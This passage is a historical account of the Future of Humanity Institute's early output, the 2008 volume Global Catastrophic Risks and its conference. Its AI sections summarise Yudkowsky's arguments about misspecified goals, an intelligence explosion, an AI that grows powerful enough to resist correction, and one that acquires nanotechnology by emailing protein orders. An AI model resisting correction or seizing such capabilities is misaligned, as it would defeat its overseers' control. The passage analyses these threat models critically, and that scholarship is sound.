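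This arrangement ended gradually. Sandberg writes that by 2010 there was still plenty of academic and public interest in enhancement, but FHI expected it to have little impact over the coming years compared with catastrophic risks and AI. The institute moved most of its effort to those subjects and hired its first two AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

### The output, and the complaint that it was scattered

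By Sandberg's count, FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007 and had another 32 in preparation. It also produced 43 other articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations. Two journal papers a month is a high rate for such a small team, and the total probably includes work people began before they arrived.

For 2008 to 2010, FHI highlighted three books and 22 journal articles, and reported 34 book chapters, 95 invited lectures and conference talks, and about 100 media appearances. The three books were the hardback and paperback of *Human Enhancement*, counted separately, and a paperback of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, first published in 2002. Two of the three events FHI organised were about cognitive enhancement. These numbers do not show that output fell after 2007, because FHI chose which articles to highlight for the later period.

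Sotala looked up the 22 articles on Google Scholar and found 59 citations in all. Bostrom and Sandberg's survey of cognitive enhancement had 39, and a paper on estimating very improbable disasters came next with five. The survey had an advantage because a draft had been on Bostrom's website since 2006. Still, the counts suggest that FHI's articles had reached other academics mainly through its work on enhancement, the subject it was about to leave.

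The Singularity Institute's 15 papers from the same period had one citation in total. Its revenue in 2009 was $628,000, not far below the roughly $711,000 that FHI had in the year to September. Sotala thought FHI's record was "a lot more impressive overall", although less focused on AI.

That lack of focus worried people who wanted to fund work on existential risk. Timelines Wiki's list of FHI publications includes, for example, a collection of essays on Wittgenstein and his interpreters. In an online discussion that Sandberg quotes, Bostrom defended the institute and blamed much of its scattered work on a lack of unrestricted money and guaranteed future funding. "We have to chase academic funding pots", he wrote, so FHI had to do some less important work. He thought it would be unfortunate if private donors then held that work against the institute.

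This is a fair account of the ENHANCE years, but it explains less of what came later. ENHANCE ended in 2008, and by 2009 nearly all of FHI's reported budget came from the School and private donors. The School paid Mandelbaum through a James Martin fellowship, and no outside grant obliged him to write about Locke. In his case, the people available and the panel's standards seem to have mattered more than the terms of the funding. Bostrom partly conceded this in the same discussion, saying that what FHI could study also depended on the abilities and interests of the staff it could recruit.

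One of Sotala's readers doubted that FHI was short of money, because it appeared to have spent only £135,815 of its £263,113 budget for the year to November 2007. But the figures seem to come from a report that FHI finished in July 2007, four months before the budget year ended, so the apparent surplus is weak evidence that FHI had money to spare.

Work for an outside funder continued on a larger scale after 2012. Amlin brought FHI a problem from insurance, where many companies use the same few mathematical models to estimate catastrophe losses. If one of these models underestimates a hazard, many insurers will charge too little to cover it and may get into trouble at the same time. FHI already had some experience of the industry because its associate Peter Taylor had started the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientific advice to insurers.

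The partners studied the biases and shared assumptions behind such failures, and in 2015 they produced a scoring system for this kind of risk. Sandberg believes the partnership was the first industry collaboration in Oxford philosophy. He admits it was "not a natural fit" for FHI, which later handed the research over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

### A blog and a roadmap

Two side projects from these years had little direct connection to risk or bioethics. One was the group blog *Overcoming Bias*, which Hanson started on 20 November 2006 with FHI's support. It dealt with rationality, meaning how people go wrong in forming beliefs and making decisions and how they might do better. Early contributors included Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache and Shackel, along with Yudkowsky and Shulman, so the blog gave people from the institute and the transhumanist email lists a common place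 to publish.

It also carried ideas that were not ready for a journal. On New Year's Day 2009 Bostrom used it to propose a "parliamentary model" for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. He suggested that they imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do whatever the delegates would agree on. He mentioned a paper in progress with Ord, but it had apparently not come out by 2018.

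*Overcoming Bias* later became Hanson's personal blog. The forum LessWrong grew out of it in February 2009 and had drawn more than a million visitors by the end of 2010. FHI and the Singularity Institute both claimed credit for LessWrong. Sotala credited the Singularity Institute because Yudkowsky had largely created the forum, and a reader described FHI's part as mainly an endorsement, a link and Hanson's posts. The forum probably reached far more people than FHI's journal articles did, but it did little for the subject's academic standing because scholars seldom cite blog posts.

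The other project concerned *whole brain emulation*. This would mean scanning a particular brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a model and running it on a computer so that it behaved as the original brain would. On 26 and 27 May 2007 FHI brought together specialists in fields such as neuroscience and computer modelling to discuss whether this could be done. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) then set out what neuroscience and computing would have to achieve first.

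The roadmap ran to 130 pages, according to the LessWrong post *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports*, and FHI issued it in its own report series. Although no journal had approved it and emulation remained a small, specialised field, the roadmap had 15 citations by September 2011, more than any of the 22 articles FHI had chosen to highlight except the survey of cognitive enhancement.

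## Editing the volume Global Catastrophic Risks

Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* on 3 July 2008, and FHI launched it at a conference two weeks later. Bostrom edited the book with Milan Ćirković, an astrobiologist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. The idea dates from 2004, the year before FHI was founded, when Ćirković was visiting Oxford.

### One book for separate risks

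People who study asteroids, influenza or nuclear weapons belong to different professions and seldom read each other's work. The editors wanted to cover these subjects together in an introduction that any educated reader could follow. They knew the collection might look arbitrary, and joked about a volume on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium".

Part of their answer was that the risks are physically connected. A large asteroid, a very large volcanic eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere, cool the climate and ruin harvests. According to Bostrom and Cirkovic, the world stored about two months' supply of grain. A larger reserve would help after any of the three disasters, but a specialist who counted its benefits for only one of them might conclude that it cost too much.

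The editors also refused to limit the book to risks that scientists can measure. They called such a limit "misplaced scientism" because it would exclude many of the largest dangers. But they admitted that their selection still leaned towards smaller, better-studied risks.

Bostrom and Cirkovic's website for the book advertised 26 experts, while the Oxford Martin School counted 25. The table of contents lists 25 chapter contributors, including both editors. The 26th is Rees, who wrote only the foreword.

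Several contributors were already known for their work elsewhere, so readers who had never heard of FHI could recognise some of them. Besides Rees and Posner, they included Yacov Haimes, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, and Frank Wilczek, who had shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics.

### The 22 chapters

Eight background chapters follow the editors' introduction. The physicist Fred Adams covers the longest timescale. Complex life on Earth has perhaps 0.9 to 1.5 billion years left before the brightening sun makes the planet too hot, and the last stars will go out in about 100 trillion years. Christopher Wills then discusses human evolution. The Neanderthals died out between 33,000 and 24,000 years ago, so at least one intelligent species has already gone extinct.

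The next three chapters are about errors of judgement. The sociologist James Hughes traced beliefs about the end of the world across several cultures and warned that hope or dread distorts most people's thinking about it. Yudkowsky surveyed the psychology of bias, and Ćirković described a bias that comes from our own survival.

Haimes, Peter Taylor and Posner then dealt with methods of response. Haimes argued that a single expected value can hide what a decision-maker most needs to know. For example, a one in ten chance of ten deaths and a one in a million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, but few governments would treat them alike. He preferred to consider outcomes of different severity separately. Taylor, FHI's associate from the insurance industry, pointed out that a model of disasters may have the wrong numbers or be the wrong model altogether. Analysts tend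 to leave out these doubts because they cannot quantify them, and so underestimate extreme events.

The other thirteen chapters each cover one risk, in three groups.

| Group | Risk | Author | A main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Super-eruptions | Michael Rampino | They happen at least once every 50,000 years on average |
| Nature | Comets and asteroids | William Napier | An object 10 km across could probably end humanity |
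| Nature | Radiation from space | Arnon Dar | The risk is very small |
| Unintended consequences | Climate change | David Frame and Myles Allen | Extreme warming is unlikely, but nobody can rule it out |
| Unintended consequences | Pandemics | Edwin Kilbourne | Travel and increasingly uniform habits help disease to spread |
| Unintended consequences | AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky | People must learn to make a superintelligence safe before they build one |
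| Unintended consequences | Particle accelerators | Frank Wilczek | Experiments pose no credible danger |
| Unintended consequences | Social collapse | Robin Hanson | Collapse could turn a limited disaster into a far larger one |
| Hostile acts | Nuclear war | Joseph Cirincione | About 26,000 weapons remained in 2007 |
| Hostile acts | Nuclear terrorism | Gary Ackerman and William Potter | The hardest step for terrorists is getting the nuclear material |
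| Hostile acts | Biotechnology | Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba | Small, hidden laboratories could make weapons that spread worldwide |
| Hostile acts | Nanotechnology | Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder | Molecular manufacturing could put devastating weapons in many hands |
| Hostile acts | Totalitarianism | Bryan Caplan | New technology or a world government could make tyranny last |

The editors admitted that their grouping of the risks was often arbitrary. They put pandemics under unintended consequences because trade and travel spread germs around the world, even though most germs arise in nature.

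### Posner's cost-benefit argument

Posner began with the tsunami that struck the Indian Ocean in December 2004. If a tsunami like it kills 250,000 people once a century, the average is 2,500 deaths a year. Warning systems would have saved many of the victims at modest cost, and he gave several reasons why governments had not built them. A disaster with a one per cent chance each year has slightly less than a ten per cent chance of happening within ten years, so a politician with a short term of office can usually ignore it. Officials also have too many other problems, and small countries hope that larger ones will pay.

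To weigh such risks against their costs, Posner needed a price for a human life. Economists infer one from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death values his life at $70 × 100,000 = $7 million, the median estimate for American workers in their prime.

The probability of a disaster is often unknown, so Posner divided what a government spends on prevention by the loss it hopes to avoid. This gives the probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year against bioterrorism. An attack that killed 100 million Americans would cost $700 trillion at $7 million a life, which he raised to $1 quadrillion to allow for the wider damage. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives a probability of 1 in 500,000 a year, which he thought was too low.

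He acknowledged that this does not prove the government should spend more. The first $2 billion might buy all the protection available, and further spending would then achieve nothing, however large the remaining danger.

Posner's most striking example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator that opened on Long Island in 2000. Some people had feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and guessed that the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year, so the expected loss was $60 million a year. The collider had cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, and he guessed that its research was worth $250 million a year.

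Posner concluded that the costs exceeded the benefits, but only narrowly. Over the ten years planned, the costs are $600 million + 10 × ($130 million + $60 million) = $2.5 billion, exactly equal to the benefits. The costs exceed the benefits only when one discounts later years, because the building cost comes first. Dar and his colleagues had put the risk at no more than about 1 in 500 million a year. At that risk, the expected loss falls to $1.2 million a year, and the benefits exceed the costs at any ordinary discount rate. The result of Posner's method depends mostly on the probability of disaster, which has to be estimated separately.

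He also used the method to argue for acting early on climate change. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that warming will cause a loss of $1 trillion in 2024, that $500 billion of emission controls would prevent it, and that in 2014 people will learn whether the loss is coming. Waiting until 2014 is better than paying for the controls immediately, because they may turn out to be unnecessary. But spending $100 billion immediately might speed up technology enough to halve their later cost.

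Posner miscalculated the discounting in this example. At his rate of three per cent, $500 billion in ten years is worth about $372 billion today, not the $425 billion he gave. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.7 × 372, or about $260 billion, while the early start costs 100 + 0.7 × 186, or about $230 billion, so his conclusion still holds.

The chapter's argument does not require the vast numbers of future people on which Bostrom's priority argument depends. Even if the $600 trillion covered only the six billion or so people then alive, it would value each of them at about $100,000, far below the American figure. Not having to count future people makes the argument easier for a government to accept. A later essay, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, relies on ordinary cost-benefit analysis for a similar reason. Most voters care only to a limited degree about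 future generations, so they might reject the costs of a policy based on those generations' interests.

Posner's 2004 book took the same approach. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) had reviewed it critically and at length in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, so economists were already paying attention to this part of the subject.

### Ćirković's argument about survival

Our long survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can exist only where life has survived. In *Observation selection effects and global catastrophic risks* (2008), Ćirković examined how this can mislead people who use the past to estimate risks.

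An invented example shows how large the error can be. A certain kind of disaster strikes 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets and prevents intelligent life from ever appearing on 450 of them. Observers therefore exist on the 500 planets that escaped and on 50 that were hit. Only nine per cent of these 550 planets have the disaster in their geological record, although it struck half of the original 1,000. Their inhabitants would underestimate its frequency by a factor of more than five.

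If a disaster strikes with probability *P* and, when it strikes, prevents observers from existing with probability *Q*, the share of observers who find it in their past is *P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*). This share is close to *P* when *Q* is small, so the record can be trusted, but it falls to zero when *Q* is 1, because the record is then always empty. The bias is therefore worst for the deadliest disasters.

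Ćirković (2008) offered another explanation for scientists' complacency in *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*. He blamed the old geological principle that "the present is key to the past", which had encouraged researchers to explain the Earth's history by slow, familiar processes. He credited Napier, among others, with helping to overturn that prejudice over the previous 25 years.

The argument about survival removes a reason for confidence, but it does not show that the danger is high. Some evidence is also unaffected by the bias. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids now crossing the Earth's orbit, and that count does not depend on how lucky our ancestors were.

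The accelerator debate is a harder case. In their summary of Wilczek's chapter, the editors gave a general argument for safety: cosmic rays more energetic than any planned experiment have struck the Earth and the moon for billions of years without causing a catastrophe. The Earth's survival is weak evidence, for the reason Ćirković gave. The survival of distant bodies is better evidence, since we could have lived to see some of them destroyed. But Wilczek also considered a change in empty space itself that would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, and nobody could survive to observe that.

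Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had found a way around this problem in 2005. If disasters that sterilise planets were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The risk researcher Alexey Turchin reports that they used the Earth's relatively late formation to calculate, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such disasters from space happen no more than once in a billion years.

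*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) later applied the argument about survival to risk estimates for asteroids, super-eruptions and exploding stars. It appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*, so the idea reached risk specialists outside philosophy.

### What reviewers thought

*Risk Analysis* also published Baum's review. He called the book "an invaluable resource" and thought global catastrophic risk was emerging as a field of its own. He liked being able to see where contributors disagreed, for instance over accelerators and climate. Posner treated abrupt warming as a present danger, while Frame and Allen, on Baum's reading, found the prevailing alarm unhelpful.

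Baum also complained that several chapters had missing references and that some chapters were clearly more authoritative than others. Of the risks left out, he thought the worst omission was biodiversity loss, which Rees had stressed in his foreword. The editors themselves had regretted not including a chapter on large-scale conventional war. Baum would also have liked the book to cover expert elicitation, a method of obtaining probabilities by systematically questioning specialists. Despite these criticisms, he agreed with the editors that nothing was more important than their subject.

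An unsigned review in *Disaster Prevention and Management* (2009) found the book "remarkably entertaining and readable" and called it "risk assessment meets science fiction". The review discussed war with extraterrestrials at length, though the topic takes up only part of Ćirković's chapter. The book's website quoted *Nature* as calling it "a mine of peer-reviewed information", which was useful praise for a new field, but a line chosen for publicity is poor evidence of what the whole review said.

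### AI as one risk among thirteen

The chapter on AI comes between those on pandemics and particle accelerators. In introducing it, the editors wrote that AI was not an imminent danger and was a more controversial cause for concern than disease, but that machines more intelligent than people were arguably "*the* main challenge" to humanity's future. At 38 pages, the chapter is the second longest of the thirteen, after the one on nuclear terrorism, although the editors warned readers not to take length as a measure of importance.

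This arrangement helped AI in one respect, since someone who bought the book for its chapters on asteroids or nuclear war would also find an argument about superintelligence. Baum was particularly glad that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, because research on these risks lacked strong institutional support.

The volume did not let readers compare AI with the other dangers very precisely. Rampino could give a frequency for super-eruptions and Cirincione a count of warheads, but nobody had a comparable figure for AI. In their conclusion, the editors sorted the main risks only roughly by when they might become serious, and put AI among the later ones, with molecular manufacturing and totalitarianism. The expert elicitation Baum wanted would at least have expressed the guesses in the same units.

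The contributors' reputations helped some subjects more than others. Wilczek had authority on accelerators as a physicist, and Haimes on managing risk as an engineer, but neither was an authority on AI. The editors turned to Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for the AI chapter.

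## The artificial intelligence chapter in the 2008 volume

Yudkowsky held no university post, and until then he had mostly written for people who already shared his interests. In June 2006 he announced drafts of his two chapters for the book in a message titled *Two draft papers*. He sent it to eight email lists, most of them for transhumanists or supporters of the Singularity Institute.

An Oxford University Press book would put Yudkowsky's argument in university libraries, beside chapters by a Nobel laureate and a federal judge, and give other scholars something to cite. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he knew of no major works on the topic to cite. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* later cited his chapter for the idea that an AI might start improving itself once it passes a threshold. A shorter version of the chapter,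 *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in a 2012 Springer volume with a critical reply by the philosopher Colin Allen.

The chapter's inclusion in the book was not much of a test of its argument. Bostrom had cited Yudkowsky's web document in 2002, so at least one of the editors already took him seriously.

### Minds unlike ours

Yudkowsky thought that the greatest danger of AI was that "people conclude too early that they understand it". One reason they do so is anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting nonhuman things to have human traits.

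He attributed the habit to evolution. Suppose a bodily mechanism needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 will have all ten, so natural selection has little chance to favour the mechanism. Complex machinery therefore evolves only from parts that nearly every member of a species already has. People everywhere share the same basic emotions, so each of us can predict others fairly well by imagining ourselves in their place.

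We use the same method on machines without noticing. Yudkowsky cited a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about God. The subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once, but in their retellings God was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the stories with God replaced by a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

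Yudkowsky argued that imagining ourselves in an AI's place is an unreliable way to predict what it will do, because human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Two AI designs might be "less similar to one another than you are to a ...", so nobody can say what AIs in general will want. He called the usual error the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after someone who concludes that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them. Predictions that AI will cure our diseases or kill us all also leave out whether it would want to.

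You can predict where a capable system will end up if you know its goal. When a friend drives you to the airport in a strange city, you cannot guess the turns, but you know the destination. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to be able to make the same kind of prediction, and he used "Friendly AI" for the knowledge they would need. A machine would not become friendly just by growing more intelligent, because being intelligent does not require having human welfare as a goal.

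Yudkowsky also answered the objection that a powerful AI could rewrite any goals its makers gave it. He argued that it could, but would need a reason to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. An AI that cared about people would likewise have a reason to keep caring about them, provided it could check its changes to itself reliably enough not to alter its goals by accident.

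The weak point of this part of the chapter is that we can infer little from the wide range of possible minds about which ones engineers will build. Engineers might copy the human brain, an approach FHI examined in its roadmap. Yudkowsky thought this was the harder route and compared it to building a jumbo jet by enlarging a bird.

### Two ways to get the goals wrong

Yudkowsky divided failures into technical and philosophical ones. In a technical failure, the designers' code does not do what they think it does. His example was Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result in as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that a program trained on smiling faces might count microscopic smileys as smiles, and that a superintelligence with that goal might fill the galaxy with them.

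Yudkowsky supported this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but the Pentagon found it no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that the story might be apocryphal. It illustrates the danger that a system can pass every test its makers set and still have learned the wrong thing. With a superintelligence, the error might show only once the machine was powerful enough to resist correction.

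Hibbard replied that the comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in general. He added that in 2004 he had replaced the proposal with one that also used people's expressions of agreement. Yudkowsky told him in an email that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but that Hibbard had published his.

A philosophical failure means successfully building the wrong thing. Yudkowsky gave the example of well-meaning programmers who build an AI to put communism into practice. They specify a political system but not the end it was supposed to serve, so the AI would have no reason in its goals to stop if people turned out to be miserable. An AI whose programmers believed the Sun went round the Earth, by contrast, could correct their mistake by looking at the evidence.

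### Fermi's reactor

These mistakes would matter less if people had time to notice and correct them. Yudkowsky thought they might not have time, because machines that improve their own design could set off Good's intelligence explosion. Sceptics pointed out that progress in AI had always been slow. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942.

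When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and at 1 or more it sustains itself. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. The crew laid the 57th on the night of 1 December, with cadmium rods in place to absorb neutrons. The next day Fermi had the last rod drawn out in stages. Each time the neutron count rose and levelled off, until at 3.25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another 12 inches and the count kept climbing.

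Yudkowsky then compared one self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average with one that triggers 1.0006. After *n* rounds, each original improvement has led to *k*^*n* new ones in the latest round:

| | *k* = 0.9994 | *k* = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Change over about 1,155 rounds | Halves | Doubles |
| 1,000 improvements after 10,000 rounds | About 2 | About 400,000 |
| Total from one improvement, including itself | About 1,670 | No limit |

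Even at the lower figure, one improvement eventually leads to well over a thousand others, but then the process stops. The two factors differ by only 0.0012. Fermi's team crossed the threshold by adding one more layer like the earlier ones, so steady work can have a sudden result. The speed of research also doesn't determine the speed of the machine, since physicists took years to build the pile but the reaction inside it ran at the speed of neutrons.

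However, how fast a reaction grows depends on the length of each round as well as on *k*. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that radioactivity in the pile doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. That is 14 doublings, or roughly a 16,000-fold increase, after which Fermi shut the pile down. At *k* = 1.0006, a doubling every two minutes means about ten rounds a second. The pile was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. If Fermi had raised *k* by another 0.65 per cent, the reaction would no longer have depended on those neutrons to grow, and he could have lost control of it.

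For AI, Yudkowsky offered only a physical argument about speed. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and he thought physics allowed a brain a million times as fast as a human one. Such a mind would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. The argument concerns only what is possible, and it leaves out any time the mind would spend waiting for experiments.

The analogy has a more serious weakness. In a pile, *k* stays much the same from one round to the next as long as nobody moves the rods. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so an AI's *k* might start well above 1 and fall below it after a few rounds. Also, nobody could calculate *k* for AI in advance, as Fermi could for the pile.

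Yudkowsky's main other evidence for a jump was our own species. By his figures, humans have brains three times as large as chimpanzees' and six times as much prefrontal cortex, the area most involved in planning. Natural selection worked on our ancestors fairly steadily, yet it produced a species that went to the Moon. He refused to give "narrow confidence intervals" for AI, and assumed large jumps partly because he thought this was cautious.

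If a jump is possible, people have to solve the problem of goals before they build the machine. Yudkowsky thought no plan should depend on watching a superintelligence, threatening it or keeping control of a button that rewards it. But he did not ask for much money. If the Gates Foundation offered $100 million for Friendly AI, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to sound relevant, and the field would fill with false solutions. He preferred grants of several years for young scientists who were already interested. Bostrom had seen the field's small size as a reason to fund it, but Yudkowsky's warning suggests there was a limit to how much more money the field could use well.

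### The companion chapter on bias

In his other chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky argued that if anyone destroys the Earth, it will probably be by mistake. He drew on decades of experiments on such mistakes, so this chapter was much better supported than the one on AI.

Several of the findings help explain why people might neglect a danger like AI. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a human extinction. People who live on flood plains turn down even heavily subsidised insurance, apparently because they treat the worst flood they have seen as the worst possible. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent disasters each have a ten per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52 per cent. Yudkowsky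 added that the thought of extinction seems to trigger a different way of thinking, in which people who would never hurt a child wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

The finding that adding detail to a story makes it less probable but often more convincing also counts against part of the AI chapter. One group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow than another group gave to the break alone. Yet in the AI chapter, after warning readers about the effect of such detail, Yudkowsky described how a fast mind might acquire nanotechnology in about a week by ordering proteins from laboratories by email and getting somebody to mix them. His argument about goals does not depend on this story and is better without it.

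### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson had commented on the draft of the AI chapter. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated its central claim on *Overcoming Bias*, with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the posts in a 730-page book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in a machine's ability.

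Both men expected machine minds to transform the world. Hanson thought that emulations of human brains would probably come first and that the economy would then grow far faster than it does now. But he doubted that one project could start small and overtake everyone else within weeks or even hours.

Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in secret until it can take over the world's industries. Hanson argued that groups of tools often go through bursts of mutual improvement, but that these bursts usually end quickly. At most three in history, he said, had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy, and he asked why anyone should expect UberTool to start another.

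Hanson gave the historical example of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The tools were excellent, but his laboratory did not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed the inventors' brains. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his posts in the debate, he compared a program that speeds itself up once to an investor who buys a single bond. If an investor instead holds $100,000 in bonds at five per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, the fund grows by four per cent a year and is about seven times as large after 50 years. An AI that became better at finding improvements would grow faster still, because its interest rate would also rise.

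Yudkowsky added that a slow, manageable rise was the least likely result. He argued that when a system's output feeds back into its own ability to improve, the process should either fizzle out or run away, and only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would keep it in between. This repeats the reactor argument and, like it, does not establish which of the two will happen.

Hanson also thought that intelligence consists mostly of knowing many things. He expected such knowledge to build up slowly, and projects that traded it to beat a project that worked alone. Yudkowsky expected more from a few deep insights into how a mind should work. In the discussion of *What I Think, If Not Why*, he gave Bayes nets as an example, a compact way to represent which facts bear on which others. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could make much use of one another's knowledge.

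Hanson's history is good evidence about technologies that people invent with ordinary human brains, and Yudkowsky was right that AI might not be one of them. But abrupt growth does not by itself put one project far ahead. A rival six months behind has 84 per cent of the leader's ability if every project's ability doubles every two years, but less than two per cent if it doubles every month. A single project can therefore win only if growth is fast compared with the time rivals need to catch up, and Yudkowsky had no measurement of either.

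The two men debated again in person in 2011. Hanson has not changed his mind, and Shapira (2024) reported in *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* that he still put the chance of an AI catastrophe below one per cent.

Recent work treats an intelligence explosion as a question about rates of return. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) uses evidence on diminishing returns to judge that, once AI does all the research, software progress is more likely than not to accelerate, even without better chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also from Forethought, defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include AI research that people still do almost entirely themselves, so under that definition the process need not begin abruptly. Yudkowsky and Soares still argue, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, that gradual progress could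 probably carry AI over a threshold, as they think it did our ancestors, but they admit they do not know how far away the threshold is.

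## Gathering the specialists: the July 2008 conference and its survey

From 17 to 20 July 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Bostrom thought it might be the first to cover the whole range of such risks, according to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent for Reason, an American magazine, sent three reports from the meeting. FHI paid for his travel but put no conditions on what he wrote. He described the first evening's audience as small and "rather dapper". Delegates paid to attend, and FHI's *Registration Form* listed a reduced rate of £40 for students.

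Sir Crispin Tickell, a retired diplomat who ran a policy programme at the James Martin Institute, gave the keynote lecture. He spoke mainly about overpopulation, worn-out farmland, water, climate, fossil fuels and the loss of species, and only later added dangerous new technology as a seventh problem. His concerns were much closer to Martin's than to Bostrom's. He then imagined looking back from 2100 on a happier world of 2.5 billion people. Bailey, who had little patience with Tickell's environmentalism, remarked that this was the world's population in 1950.

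### Twenty-one lectures

The Future of Humanity Institute's (2008) programme lists 21 lectures, including the keynote. FHI grouped them under four themes (contexts, nature, hostile acts and unintended consequences), but sorting them by subject shows more clearly what they covered.

| Subject | Lectures | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Space and the fate of the universe | 4 | Adams; Dar; Morrison; Napier |
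| How people think about catastrophe and govern it | 4 | Hughes; Rayner; Wiener; Yudkowsky |
| Environment and climate | 3 | Frame; Tickell; Wills |
| Disease and biotechnology | 2 | Nouri; Oxford |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | Cirincione; Potter and Ackerman |
| Social collapse and insurance | 2 | Hanson; Taylor |
| Accelerators and errors in risk estimates | 2 | Mangano; Hillerbrand, Sandberg and Ord |
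| Nanotechnology | 1 | Treder and Phoenix |
| AI | 1 | Yudkowsky |

Contributors to the 2008 volume gave 14 of the lectures. The newcomers included David Morrison, NASA's leading expert on asteroid threats; the virologist John Oxford; Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; and Jonathan Wiener, a Duke University law professor who was president of the Society for Risk Analysis. Nobody came from a university computer science department.

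Some of the talks were more hopeful than the book. Ali Nouri had warned in his chapter about small, hidden laboratories, but in his lecture he argued that biotechnology was becoming more automated and centralised, which gave governments and companies a chance to build in safeguards. Morrison reported that astronomers had already found more than 80 per cent of the most dangerous asteroids near the Earth, although no international body was responsible for deflecting one.

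Wiener spoke about what he called "the tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people ruin something they share, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking a little more. Societies can learn to manage this because they see the fish disappearing. Very rare catastrophes give no such warning, and Wiener asked whether governments could ever learn to prevent them. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2002 about the limits of trial and error, but Wiener headed the profession that FHI most needed to convince.

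Hanson argued that what we should do about extreme disasters depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive them. If they differ little, an event slightly worse than one that kills most of humanity would kill everyone, so the only hope is to prevent it. If they differ a lot, it may be worth increasing the difference by building refuges, from which a few survivors could start again.

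AI had 50 minutes on the last morning, when Yudkowsky gave his second talk. His first, on the Friday, was about how to think rationally about the end of the world. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, the second repeated the main argument of his chapter and stressed how AI differs from other threats. He said there would be no final battle against a hostile superintelligence, nowhere to hide and only one attempt at building a friendly one. He recommended a lot of mathematical research, which Bailey thought was "somewhat self-serving" advice from an employee of the Singularity Institute. Hughes wondered aloud how long it would be before "Sarah Connor Brigades", named after the heroine of the *Terminator* films, started shooting AI researchers.

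### Two doubters

Hughes's own lecture took up the theme of his chapter. He argued that millennialism, the belief that the present order will soon give way to a transformed world, tends to make people too optimistic, too pessimistic, fatalistic or messianic. He wrote in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) that modern talk of technological utopia or doom reflects the same psychology, even among people with no religion. He thought people who knew about these habits of mind could judge the risks better, and he did not conclude that the dangers were imaginary.

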